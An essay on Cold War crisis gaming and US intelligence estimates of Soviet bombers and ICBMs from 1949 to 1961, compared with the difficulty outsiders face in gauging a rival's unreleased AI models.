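# Countable Forces in Cold War Crisis Games and Hidden Progress in AI Development

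## What a crisis game is and what it means to count a rival's forces

In a political-military crisis game, teams play governments in an invented international confrontation and decide, move by move, what those governments do. American scholars, officers and officials took up such games in the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear forces against each other. The players usually received figures for the missiles, aircraft and divisions on both sides. In recent years, similar exercises have dealt with rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI), where comparable figures are much harder to supply. A government can sometimes count a rival's missiles from photographs, but a photograph of the building that houses the rival's newest AI model does not show what the model can do.

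### How a crisis game runs

The crisis game is related to the older war game. Bloomfield explained in *Political Gaming* (1959) that material things generally decide the result of a war game, and one side wins. Bloomfield, who had helped run political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that victory meant very little in a political game, which depends on human judgement. Designers at RAND, a research corporation in California that worked for the US Air Force, at first tried giving numerical values to political and economic factors too. They dropped the idea early because the numbers oversimplified the world.

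A crisis game usually has two teams, Blue for one's own side and Red for the adversary, and a group of umpires called Control that runs the world around them. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), a guide drawn from some thirty years of such exercises at RAND, explains that each team starts with a written scenario, normally set between six months and two years in the future, and a "fact book" on the capabilities of the forces and agencies that it and its opponent command. The military part of the fact book resembles what soldiers call an order of battle, a list of a side's units and weapons with their numbers and locations.

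The team then argues for three or four hours and writes down its move. A move contains orders to the team's own agencies, messages to other governments, and orders to be carried out if certain things happen before the next round. Both teams normally hand in their moves at the same time. Control works out the combined result, moves the game's clock forward by minutes, hours or days, and writes up the new situation. A typical game has three or four rounds, though some have fewer. SIGMA I-64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam catalogued by the Hoover Institution, had only two moves over four days in April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen players.

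Blue may order an air strike, but Control decides how well it goes. Control also plays the intelligence services. After each round it gives the teams different descriptions of the same events, each limited to what that team's government would probably know. According to Jones, teams nearly always want more information, and they may ask for it in writing. Control supplies it if it thinks a real government would have it by then, and otherwise refuses.

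Control has to decide whether Red has a weapon and whether Blue could find out. If real intelligence agencies have a decent estimate, Control can use it. If nobody outside the rival government knows, Control has to invent both the weapon and the extent of Blue's ignorance, and the players' decisions then depend partly on what Control invented.

There is a further filter, since Control is supposed to admit only events that the players will find plausible. Bloomfield recalled that some MIT students playing a game in 1958 anticipated the rebellion of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. The umpires doubted that such a thing was plausible, and then it happened. A capability that would surprise everybody may have trouble getting into a game in the first place. (Jones and Bloomfield both warned against treating games as forecasts, for this and other reasons.)

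### Five questions about one missile site

Counting a rival's forces involves at least five questions: whether a weapon exists, how many the rival has, how well they work, where they are, and whether the rival will use them. An analyst can answer one of these very well and know almost nothing about another.

A missile site in western Cuba is a good test case for counting a rival's forces. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, photographed it. Two days later Arthur Lundahl, the government's chief photo interpreter, and Sidney Graybeal, a missile analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), took the pictures to President Kennedy. The meeting was recorded, and the transcript is in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962).

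**Does it exist?** The missiles existed. Graybeal later told an interviewer, in a transcript at the National Security Archive, that the canvas-covered objects left him in no doubt that offensive missiles were in Cuba. But the people in the room were worried about missiles with nuclear warheads, and the interpreters had found no warheads. They saw no fence, isolated area or unusual security. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked about a hardened installation near Havana that might be a warhead store. Lundahl replied that "from photos alone I cannot attest to that". Another speaker, whom the transcribers took to be the CIA's Marshall Carter, saw little reason to ship this type of missile without nuclear warheads, which was a sensible inference about Soviet planning that no photograph had confirmed.

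Lundahl reported at least eight missile trailers at the main site and at least six at a second site about five miles away. A third encampment had tents but no visible missiles. Graybeal thought more missiles might be standing under the trees. When Kennedy's advisers met again that evening, the figure had become sixteen or possibly twenty-four, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The John F. Kennedy Library's text of that meeting shows that the analysts based this figure on the number of launchers, with an allowance for back-up missiles. The missiles were 67 feet long and photographed in the open with a good camera, but the count still rose from at least fourteen to perhaps twenty-four within a day.

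The interpreters could measure the trailers' loads in Cuba very precisely, but the measurements did not show which type of missile they were. The Soviet army had one missile about 68 feet long with a range of up to 700 miles, and another about 73 feet long with a range of 1,100. The objects in Cuba measured about 67 feet. They were the shorter-range type if that was the full length, but probably the longer-range type if the crews had not yet fitted the nose cones, which would add four or five feet.

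A CIA memorandum of the same day, reprinted in the CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962*, shows why those few feet mattered. With nuclear warheads, the 700-mile missile could reach Savannah, New Orleans and seven bases of the US bomber and tanker fleet. The 1,100-mile missile could reach eighteen such bases and Washington. By the evening the analysts favoured the longer range, partly because they saw none of the radar and liquid-oxygen equipment they associated with the shorter-range type. The memorandum also put the missiles' accuracy at 1 to 1.5 nautical miles. A photograph of a trailer can't show accuracy, so the figure presumably came from what the agency already believed about these types.

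Counting a rival's forces also includes judging their readiness. Graybeal recalled for the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Kennedy's first question was how soon the missiles could be fired. Graybeal knew that launching the one missile near its launcher would take roughly two to three hours if the crew had already checked everything, but he did not know whether they had. That evening, Carter estimated that the missiles could be operational within two weeks.

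**Where is it?** This is the question photographs answer best. Lundahl could give the distances between the probable launch positions in feet. But the answer can go out of date, because these missiles travelled by road. At a later briefing, Lundahl told Kennedy that two of them had moved between flights and that he did not know where they had gone. Not knowing where weapons are also means an attack needs more sorties. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's text of the morning meeting, McNamara expected an air attack to need several hundred because nobody knew where Cuba's aircraft were.

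**Will the rival use it?** This question is about the rival's intent, whereas the other four are about its capabilities. Better cameras help answer it only indirectly.

Kennedy asked his advisers why the Soviets had put the missiles there and got several answers. Perhaps Moscow was dissatisfied with its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles able to reach one superpower from the other. Perhaps Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted Americans to learn what living near hostile missiles was like, or wanted something to trade for Berlin. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the warheads might not have arrived and the missiles might to that extent be a bluff, but he said they were no less offensive because Washington could have no proof. The photographs were consistent with all of these explanations. Moscow had similar trouble predicting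 Washington's actions. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, observed that the Soviets had tried to calculate what the United States could do and had been wrong about what it would do.

Two of Kennedy's advisers disagreed over how much weight to put on Soviet intent. McNamara planned against capability. He wanted any air strike to come before the missiles were operational, because he could not promise to destroy them all before a launch and did not know what control Moscow had over the warheads. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, was less sure that this was the critical point. He reasoned about intent: firing the missiles would mean general nuclear war, a much larger decision for the Soviets than whether to save some launchers from bombing. McNamara's approach made everything depend on when the missiles would be ready, which was one of the things the analysts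 knew least about, even though it looks more cautious because it required no guess about Khrushchev's mind.

### The same questions about an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce these numbers through training, in which a program makes predictions about enormous amounts of text or other data and the numbers are adjusted slightly each time to reduce the errors. Training takes a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system. Compute comes from specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An outsider may be able to observe the chips, the buildings and the electricity use.

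A developer can keep a finished model on its own computers, so outsiders may not know it exists. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write software or run experiments. During internal deployment, outsiders know of the model only if somebody tells them or they steal the information. The model's existence is then what theorists of conflict call private information, something that one side in a dispute knows and the other does not.

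Each additional missile needs its own engine, fuel, launcher and crew, while another copy of an AI model needs only storage space and a way to move the file. It is therefore almost pointless to count the copies a rival owns. The number it can run at once matters more, and is roughly its available compute divided by the compute each copy needs. An outsider might estimate the available compute from buildings and power lines, but the compute needed per copy depends on engineering inside the company. If the engineers halve it, the same building can run twice as many copies.

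Quality is the hardest of the five, mainly because of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Suppose two companies each own 100,000 identical chips, and one finds a training method that reaches the same result with a quarter of the compute. That company can now train as though it had 400,000 chips running the old method, but the two sites still look identical from above. Graybeal could at least use the physical rule that a longer missile of a known family flew further. A model has no outward dimension that indicates its capability in this way, and even its file size is a poor guide.

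The alternative is to test the model, which requires access to it. Anyone can test a released model, and the results are informative, but they cover only the tasks in the test and can change with the instructions, tools and time the tester gives it. A low score may reflect a weak model or a poorly designed test. The developer is often the only tester of an unreleased model, and it can misjudge the model for the same reasons.

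This gets worse when the thing to be detected is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, so two experts with full access to the same model could still disagree about whether it was AGI. Lundahl's audience might argue over whether an object under canvas was a 700-mile or an 1,100-mile missile, but a look under the canvas would have ended the argument.

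Chips stay in the data centres that house them and are hard to hide in large numbers, but a model can be stored in several places at once and moved over a network. An attack on a data centre would destroy compute, which might matter a great deal, but it would not destroy a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

Finally, a rival might put an AI model to hostile use without any visible preparation. Photo interpreters studying Cuba looked for fences and storage sites because a nuclear warhead is a separate object that someone has to guard, move and attach. With an AI model there may be no such object. The model that repairs a customer's software may also be able to find weak points in a foreign government's software, and switching between the two jobs can take no more than a new instruction.

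### Two claims, both matters of degree

How countable Cold War forces were depends on the date, as does how hidden AI progress is. Comparisons between the Cold War and the present tend to overstate both by treating the forces as fully countable and AI progress as invisible.

Kennedy's advisers had no count of the Soviet missiles in Cuba until the film of 14 October came back, although Bundy believed that Moscow had decided to send them in early summer and had been deploying them since August. On a larger scale, Americans feared a Soviet lead in ICBMs, the "missile gap", from 1957 until better evidence disproved it in 1961. The United States had to acquire the ability to count Soviet forces, and it did so only for some weapons and some of the five questions, while warheads and intentions remained difficult.

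The claim about AI also needs qualifying. Satellites can photograph data centres, and outsiders can test whatever a developer releases. Mainly, unreleased models and the methods behind them are hidden, and how much is hidden changes whenever a company publishes a result, releases a model or withholds one. An analyst today may well know more about where a rival's chips are than McNamara knew about where Cuba's aircraft were, but probably knows less about the best model running on those chips than Graybeal knew about the missile under the canvas.

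## 1949 to 1961: estimating Soviet bombers and missiles before satellites

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at a test site in Kazakhstan, sooner than US intelligence had expected. In July the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. A CIA memorandum repeated both dates on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

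On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that was far more radioactive than usual. Other aircraft collected more samples from the same air mass, and American chemists measured the radioactive elements in them. A nuclear explosion produces these elements in characteristic proportions, and they decay at different known rates, so the chemists could tell that a bomb had gone off and roughly when. President Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

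The samples showed that the Soviets had built a bomb but were little help in estimating how many they had. A successful test shows that a design works and that the builder had enough plutonium for at least one bomb. The size of the stockpile depends on how much plutonium the reactors produce and how much each bomb uses. A country that makes 60 kilograms of plutonium a year could build ten bombs at six kilograms each, or fifteen at four, and any error in the production estimate causes a proportional error in the number of bombs. Bombs also need aircraft or missiles to carry them, and over the following decade American analysts argued mostly about these.

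### The bomber gap

The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, was the first Soviet aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb to the United States, though only on a one-way flight. In 1954 the Soviets showed a much better aircraft, a four-engined jet that Americans called the Bison. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of Soviet strategic policy in the 1950s, the Soviets flew about ten Bisons past a reviewing stand in 1955, probably all they had, and then flew the same aircraft past again in different formations.

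Observers thought they had seen at least 20 bombers. Air forces never have every aircraft fit to fly, so analysts applied a standard allowance and concluded that the Soviets might own 40. The Soviets had already doubled the apparent number of bombers in the air, so the estimate was about four times the number actually flown.

In July 1955 three examples of another heavy bomber, the turboprop Bear, appeared at an air show near Moscow. Analysts now believed a large build-up had begun and rapidly raised their production estimates. Americans began to fear a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in long-range bombers.

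The March 1956 estimate, which the CIA reprinted, shows how the projections worked. The drafters had only fragments of evidence about 1959, so they asked what Soviet leaders would need by then. They reasoned that missiles would not be ready in quantity, so Moscow would have to rely on bombers and would put substantial effort into building them. They warned that the Soviets might change their production goals or concentrate on missiles instead, and by the late 1950s the Soviets had done so.

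U-2s first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Their photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons. This cast doubt on the high estimates but did not refute them, since the aircraft might have been at other bases. Analysts kept overstating heavy-bomber production until the end of 1957, and their projections came close to reality only in 1958. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. In 1954, before the air display, US analysts had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which seems to have been more accurate than the projections that replaced it.

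### Four rockets and 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and in October and November the Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II. In December the US intelligence agencies issued SNIE 11-10-57, a special National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on a single subject. An NIE is the agencies' agreed written judgement on a question, in which an agency that disagrees can record a dissent. The estimate's text is in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957).

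The drafters had evidence from four launches, all at Tyuratam, a new test range in Kazakhstan. Two of the rockets had carried the satellites. The other two might have been ICBMs, but apart from Soviet statements, the only evidence of how far they could fly was the length of the test range, about 3,500 nautical miles. The intelligence director of the Joint Staff, which serves the US service chiefs, thought these two launches were rehearsals for the satellites. If so, the Soviets had not yet begun testing a specific ICBM.

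The drafters estimated the missile's probable range from the announced weight of the second satellite, 1,120 pounds. Lifting that much required either a third rocket stage or a very powerful first stage. They thought a three-stage missile would be inefficient and unreliable, so they favoured the powerful first stage, which could send a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were accepting the Soviets' figure for the satellite's weight but disregarding their statement that the rocket had three stages.

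The drafters expected the Soviets to have a first operational ICBM capability, with up to ten prototype missiles, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They based this estimate on Soviet test practice. At an older range, the Soviets had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since mid-1953, 22 of them in August 1957 alone. The drafters supposed that an ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights and that the Soviets could work up to three or four flights a month. At that rate, testing would take about five to seventeen months.

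The drafters wrote that they had picked the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily and had no evidence that Moscow planned any such programme. They knew of no factory making ICBMs in quantity and no launch site for using them, so they asked whether the Soviet economy could carry out a hypothetical 500-missile programme. It would need a peak output of about 40 missiles a month, roughly 28,000 men to operate the sites, and between 2.2 and 3.5 billion dollars, depending on how well the sites were protected. They concluded that the economy could support this and that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs two or at most three years after the first ten.

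The next estimate, NIE 11-5-58 of August 1958 (State Department Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*), moved the date for the first ten missiles to 1959. It said the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. A footnote repeated that the larger numbers were arbitrary, not an estimate of what the Soviets needed or had. A February 1959 review, released by the CIA (1959), records a slightly later preferred date for 500 missiles, probably 1962 but possibly as early as 1961. A November 1958 paper, also released by the CIA (1958), called the Soviet ICBM threat up to then "largely psychological".

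Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, explained in a draft note of February 1961 why the analysts published such numbers. He thought the evidence on Soviet missile testing was reasonably firm, but the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that the analysts would rather have given no figures. They felt they had no choice because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer. The note is preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

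The State Department's intelligence director made a stronger case for capacity figures in 1961. He argued that when the evidence is too thin to fix the actual number, a policymaker needs to know the largest force that the evidence does not rule out. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding how to protect bombers, but people can easily mistake a maximum for a prediction when it is repeated without the footnote explaining it.

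### Launch sites that nobody could find

The Soviet Union tested fewer missiles than predicted. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of missile experts that met under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft in November 1958 and again in August 1959. At the first meeting, the panel expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959. By the second, there had been 15 more, for a total of 25 in two years. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and gave up the earlier belief in a crash effort.

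In NIE 11-8-59, approved in February 1960, the agencies finally made a forecast. They also began counting missiles on launchers, because missiles in storage could not be fired. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, as published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, projects 140 to 200 ICBMs on launcher by mid-1961, out of a total stock of 175 to 270. Parkinson and Potter write that the low figure assumed one factory and the high figure two.

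The agencies also calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launcher in mid-1961 to severely damage unprotected American missile sites and the airfields of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US bomber force. The majority thought that Moscow would not pay for a crash programme on that scale, because some American bombers and submarines would survive anyway. The Air Force thought that the Soviets were after "decisive military superiority" and projected 640 missiles by mid-1963, against the majority's 350 to 450. The projections differed because the agencies disagreed about Soviet intent.

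Meanwhile the search for launch sites was going badly. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and listed four others as possible. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose route would have taken it over two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended.

The analysts could attribute the missing sites to the large areas that no U-2 had photographed, but the missing signs of construction were harder to explain. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile-production analysts, calculated from American experience that 500 operational missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, an effort so large that someone should have noticed it.

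The agencies disagreed more about what a failure to find missile sites meant than about any single photograph. When the chance of spotting any one site is low, finding nothing at a particular place means little, but finding nothing anywhere is stronger evidence against a large programme than a small one. If each launch complex had a 30 per cent chance of being detected (an invented figure) and detections were independent, the chance of missing all of ten complexes would be 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. The Army's intelligence chief reasoned along these lines in 1960, complaining that his colleagues dismissed "negative indications" as insufficient and therefore made their estimates too high. The Air Force in effect replied that detections were not independent, since the same Soviet secrecy might be hiding every site.

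Neither side could prove its case, and the agencies still disagreed in the next estimate, NIE 11-8-60 of August 1960 (State Department Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*). The estimate set out three hypothetical Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the agencies chose among them. The Army and Navy chose the lowest figure, the Director of Central Intelligence the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The other participants settled between the middle and highest figures. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes.

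In June 1961 the agencies still had not confirmed any Soviet launch site away from the test range. The technical annex to NIE 11-8-61, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), instead estimates the number of launchers from factory output. The agencies reasoned that one large factory could reach 10 to 15 missiles a month and produce a total of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After deductions for tests and space launches, 125 to 200 would be left for operational use. The annex also assumes three missiles for every two launchers and about two months' output in transit to the sites. On those assumptions, the factory could have supplied missiles for roughly 70 to 115 launchers.

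The agencies' actual estimate was 50 to 100, based on their sense of the programme's pace and of how much their coverage had missed. Analysts had not identified the factory, but they had narrowed it down to a few large plants and thought the city of Kuybyshev was the most likely location.

### The revision of September 1961

Three kinds of evidence ended the deadlock. The first came from Corona, a secret satellite programme that photographed the Soviet Union and returned the film to earth in capsules. In August 1960 a Corona satellite carrying 20 pounds of film returned the first usable satellite pictures of the country. The pictures provided no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A mission in December photographed Plesetsk, and analysts identified two ICBM complexes in film from June and July 1961.

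The satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. By September, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM sites were most likely. They had also learned what to look for, because the launch areas at the test range closely resembled those in the field. NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reproduced by the State Department Office of the Historian, lists five confirmed or possible complexes. Analysts had suspected three of them beforehand, but many other places they had suspected turned out to contain no ICBM complex. With coverage this broad, analysts could also treat the absence of a complex as evidence.

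The second contribution came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British. In a May 1961 report he called the missile gap a hoax, saying that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when there was practically none, though the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. His word alone was not enough for the analysts, and the June estimate put what appears to be his information in a footnote, without naming him. But he also supplied secret documents on how the missile forces were organised, and his account offered an explanation for the missing sites other than poor coverage.

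The third was monitoring tests and other activity at Tyuratam. In late October 1960 an unusual number of aircraft flew there from Moscow and the missile-building city of Dnepropetrovsk, and the range then went quiet for three months. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Nedelin, commander of the rocket forces, had died in an air crash. Informants later spoke of an explosion and hundreds of casualties. Analysts concluded that a new type of missile had blown up on its first test. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed the new type, which analysts named the SS-7, and a launch in April revealed another, the SS-8.

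These missiles led analysts to reinterpret the earlier evidence. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts had known most of this, but the missile's reliability in flight had misled them into expecting the Soviets to deploy it widely. They now concluded that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for one that was easier to handle.

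On 21 September the agencies put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. They projected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, largely by counting construction. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes of eight launchers, with six complexes already under construction and two about to begin. Those 64 launchers plus the existing 10 made 74. For the high figure, they assumed twelve complexes and an existing force of 25, for a total of 121.

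The Air Force did not accept the cut. Its intelligence chief still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers. In his dissent in the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he cited the early availability and good performance of their first ICBM, the same two facts that had misled everyone else.

### How large was the error?

The six estimates use different measures. The first two deal with missiles, and their larger numbers are capacities. From February 1960, the main figures are numbers of launchers that the agencies expected to exist.

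| Estimate and date | Main judgement on ICBMs | Dissents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | "up to 10 prototype ICBMs" between mid-1958 and mid-1959; capacity for 100 about a year later and 500 after two or three years | Army: shorter range at first. Joint Staff: ICBM flight tests not yet begun; ten reliable missiles in about mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-5-58, August 1958 | Ten prototypes in 1959; "technical and industrial capability" for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | None in the summary on these figures |
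| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | "on the order of 140–200 ICBMs on launcher in mid-1961" | Army and Navy: about 140. State, Joint Staff and Air Force: towards 200. Air Force much higher from 1963 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence: 400 launchers by mid-1963 | Air Force: 700. Army and Navy: 200. Others: between 400 and 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | "in the range of 50-100 operational ICBM launchers" in mid-1961 | State: 75–125. Army and Navy: "a few". Air Force: at least 120 |
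| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | "in the range of 10-25 launchers" at present | Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961 |

According to Parkinson and Potter, analysts later established that there were four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The next table compares these numbers with the majority forecasts, with the ratio of forecast to actual launchers in brackets.

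| Middle of | Launchers later established | Forecast of February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 4 | 35 (9) | | |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 (35–50) | 50–100 (13–25) | 10–25 (3–6), for September |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 (7–9) | 100–200 (3–5) | |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 (4–5) | 150–300 (2–3) | 75–125 (0.8–1.4) |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the actual number. The ratio is so large partly because the actual number was only four. It falls for later years, but the excess grows, from 136–196 launchers in mid-1961 to 259–359 in mid-1963. SAC's commanders would care how many extra missiles they had to survive, while a historian judging the analysts' method might prefer the ratio.

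The 1957 figure of 500 counted missiles, while the actual figure of four in 1961 counted launchers, so the estimate was not wrong by a factor of 125. The 1957 estimate assumed two missiles for each launcher, so its 500 missiles meant 250 launchers. More importantly, the 500 was an estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. The small number of launchers in 1961 shows that Moscow did not carry out such a programme, but not whether it could have.

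The actual forecast in the 1957 estimate was the date of the first ten Soviet missiles, and it was also wrong. Parkinson and Potter list no operational launchers for January 1960, six months after the forecast period ended.

In June 1961 the Army and Navy dissented, putting the current Soviet force at "a few" launchers, which was almost exactly right. Sixteen months earlier they had expected about 140 launchers by that date, 35 times too many. They deserve credit for changing their minds sooner than the others, but nobody had been right all along.

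### Why the high figures lasted

Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. They had some reason to, since Soviet claims about missile tests had generally proved true. Unlike those claims, however, this one was about production, which American monitoring could not check.

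In November 1957 a committee chaired by Rowan Gaither secretly warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets could have a significant ICBM force by the end of 1959. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* describes how the Gaither committee's conclusions reached the press and how the supposed missile gap influenced the very close presidential election of 1960.

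His successor, Thomas Gates, testified in January 1960 that there was no gap. He explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson thought this looked like changing the yardstick to get a better measurement, and his committees questioned Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, for most of a day. Dulles answered that the new figures also rested on more evidence. He was right that the estimate should be lower, but the reduced estimate he was defending was the one for 140 to 200 launchers.

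The armed services also had a stake in the estimates. Parkinson and Potter write that the dissents of 1960 served the short-term interests of the individual services. Air Force generals were publicly challenging Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from several senators, including John Kennedy. The Air Force also kept its own list of suspected launch sites, and the interagency missile committee had to formally request the evidence behind it. But a service's interest in an estimate does not show that the estimate is wrong. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so had reason to prefer low figures, which turned out to be closer to the truth.

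The public correction began four days after the September estimate, when the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a missile gap, reported that the estimate of the maximum Soviet force had dropped from about 200 missiles to well under 50. The administration publicly claimed American superiority in October.

The CIA's own explanation is a November 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, part of the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*. Stoertz admitted that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but he argued that they had contributed to the crisis without causing it. He thought the main causes were the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and the public comparison of estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programmes. The intelligence agencies had neither made those comparisons nor published their estimates.

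Stoertz blamed the errors on Soviet secrecy and American inexperience with missiles. Analysts had refused to conclude from a lack of evidence that the missiles did not exist, and had assumed a smooth build-up because they thought ICBMs were so valuable to Moscow. They missed the possibility that a missile could test well but be too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers.

Most of this agrees with the estimates. But Stoertz was preparing a talking paper for senior CIA officials, and he criticizes the agency's figures less harshly than the people who quoted them. The figure of 500 missiles may have been arbitrary, but the agencies chose a round and frightening number, attached dates to it, and repeated it the following year, so hurried readers could hardly be expected to treat it as an exercise in Soviet industrial economics.

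## 1954 to 1964: how crisis games described the enemy's forces

While the intelligence agencies argued over Soviet launchers, the organisers of crisis games had to give their players some account of Soviet forces, and they usually treated that account as settled. In the published papers on these games, players misjudge what the other side wants, how far it will go and what its allies will do, but hardly ever how many weapons it has.

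*Beyond the Black Box* (Mobley, 1987), a naval officer's thesis on strategic gaming, broadly defined a game as a competition in which no side has perfect intelligence on the other. By that definition, two teams can read the same list of forces and still be playing a game if they hide their plans from each other.

### RAND and MIT

In the mid-1950s two divisions at RAND, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, built competing versions of a Cold War game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of these games, the mathematicians tried to quantify international politics so that they could analyze it with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Players used nuclear weapons in several of the mathematicians' games but never in the social scientists' version. In one of the mathematicians' games, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using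 hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries.

The social scientists objected that their colleagues' game still depended on judgement, which was now hidden in the definitions of the variables. The same objection applies to force figures. A player given only the 1955 total for Soviet bombers could not have seen the guesses behind it about how many aircraft had flown past and how many had stayed on the ground.

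W. P. Davison recalled that players in the social scientists' game felt a "sense of crushing responsibility" and often became extremely cautious. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this to the game's realism, which engaged the players' emotions. Realism may be the cause, but the two games differed in too many ways for a comparison to show that. Davison connected the caution with the destructiveness of the weapons, which players could know without an accurate count of them.

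New facts could enter a RAND game during play. Bloomfield described two non-playing teams there. The umpires ruled on whether each proposed move was plausible before the team could carry it out. A "nature" team invented events, started crises in other parts of the world and livened up the game when play slowed. The nature team could presumably have announced a new Soviet weapon. Bloomfield reported that a 1956 game at Santa Monica involved the speed of Soviet technological advance, a subject that was soon in the newspapers, but he did not explain who had introduced it or whether one team knew about it before the other.

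At MIT, Bloomfield preferred to keep the game's subject and maps from the players until it began. They often learned of the crisis from invented press releases, which started perhaps two days before the opening move and included leaks about military dispositions. For one game the staff also produced a nightly newspaper, the *Weltbild*, and later versions had columns imitating well-known journalists, including Joseph Alsop, who did much to promote the idea of a missile gap. A newspaper leak would have been a natural way to give players a wrong figure, since real leaks are often wrong, but Bloomfield mentioned no case of this.

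He did worry that information travelled too fast in games. He thought that an efficient staff did a poor job of reproducing the delays that trouble real decision-makers, and that putting the teams too close together made this worse.

Bloomfield also thought it very important that each team write down its goals and its estimate of the situation before the first move. After the game, the organisers could compare these papers with what had happened. The same comparison could have revealed a team's mistaken belief about the enemy's forces, but only if the game had allowed the team to form one.

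For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) asked the 148 people who had served as senior participants in nine MIT games since 1958 what they thought of the method, and 82 responded. About a fifth of the respondents said that players found it hard to grasp a scenario set several years ahead and to accept several new assumptions at once, which was one of the most common criticisms. Barringer and Whaley observed that no scenario can specify everything, and that players fill the gaps with their own assumptions about the present.

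This matters for force figures because many of the players came from the State Department, the Defense Department and agencies including the CIA. If the scenario left out Soviet missiles, such players would hardly have assumed there were none. When Bloomfield ran his first large game at MIT's Endicott House in the autumn of 1958, the official estimate at the time allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 or 1962, and some of the players may have known that figure. Barringer and Whaley also found that games mostly made players more aware of things they already knew. If what players believed was wrong, a game could easily have made them more confident in it.

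### Berlin and the Pentagon

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied threats and bargaining, ran crisis games about Berlin for American officials in September 1961, the month after East Germany began building the Wall. A fact book prepared for a game that month could quickly go out of date. On 21 September the official estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers fell from 50–100 to 10–25, still well above the four that analysts later established.

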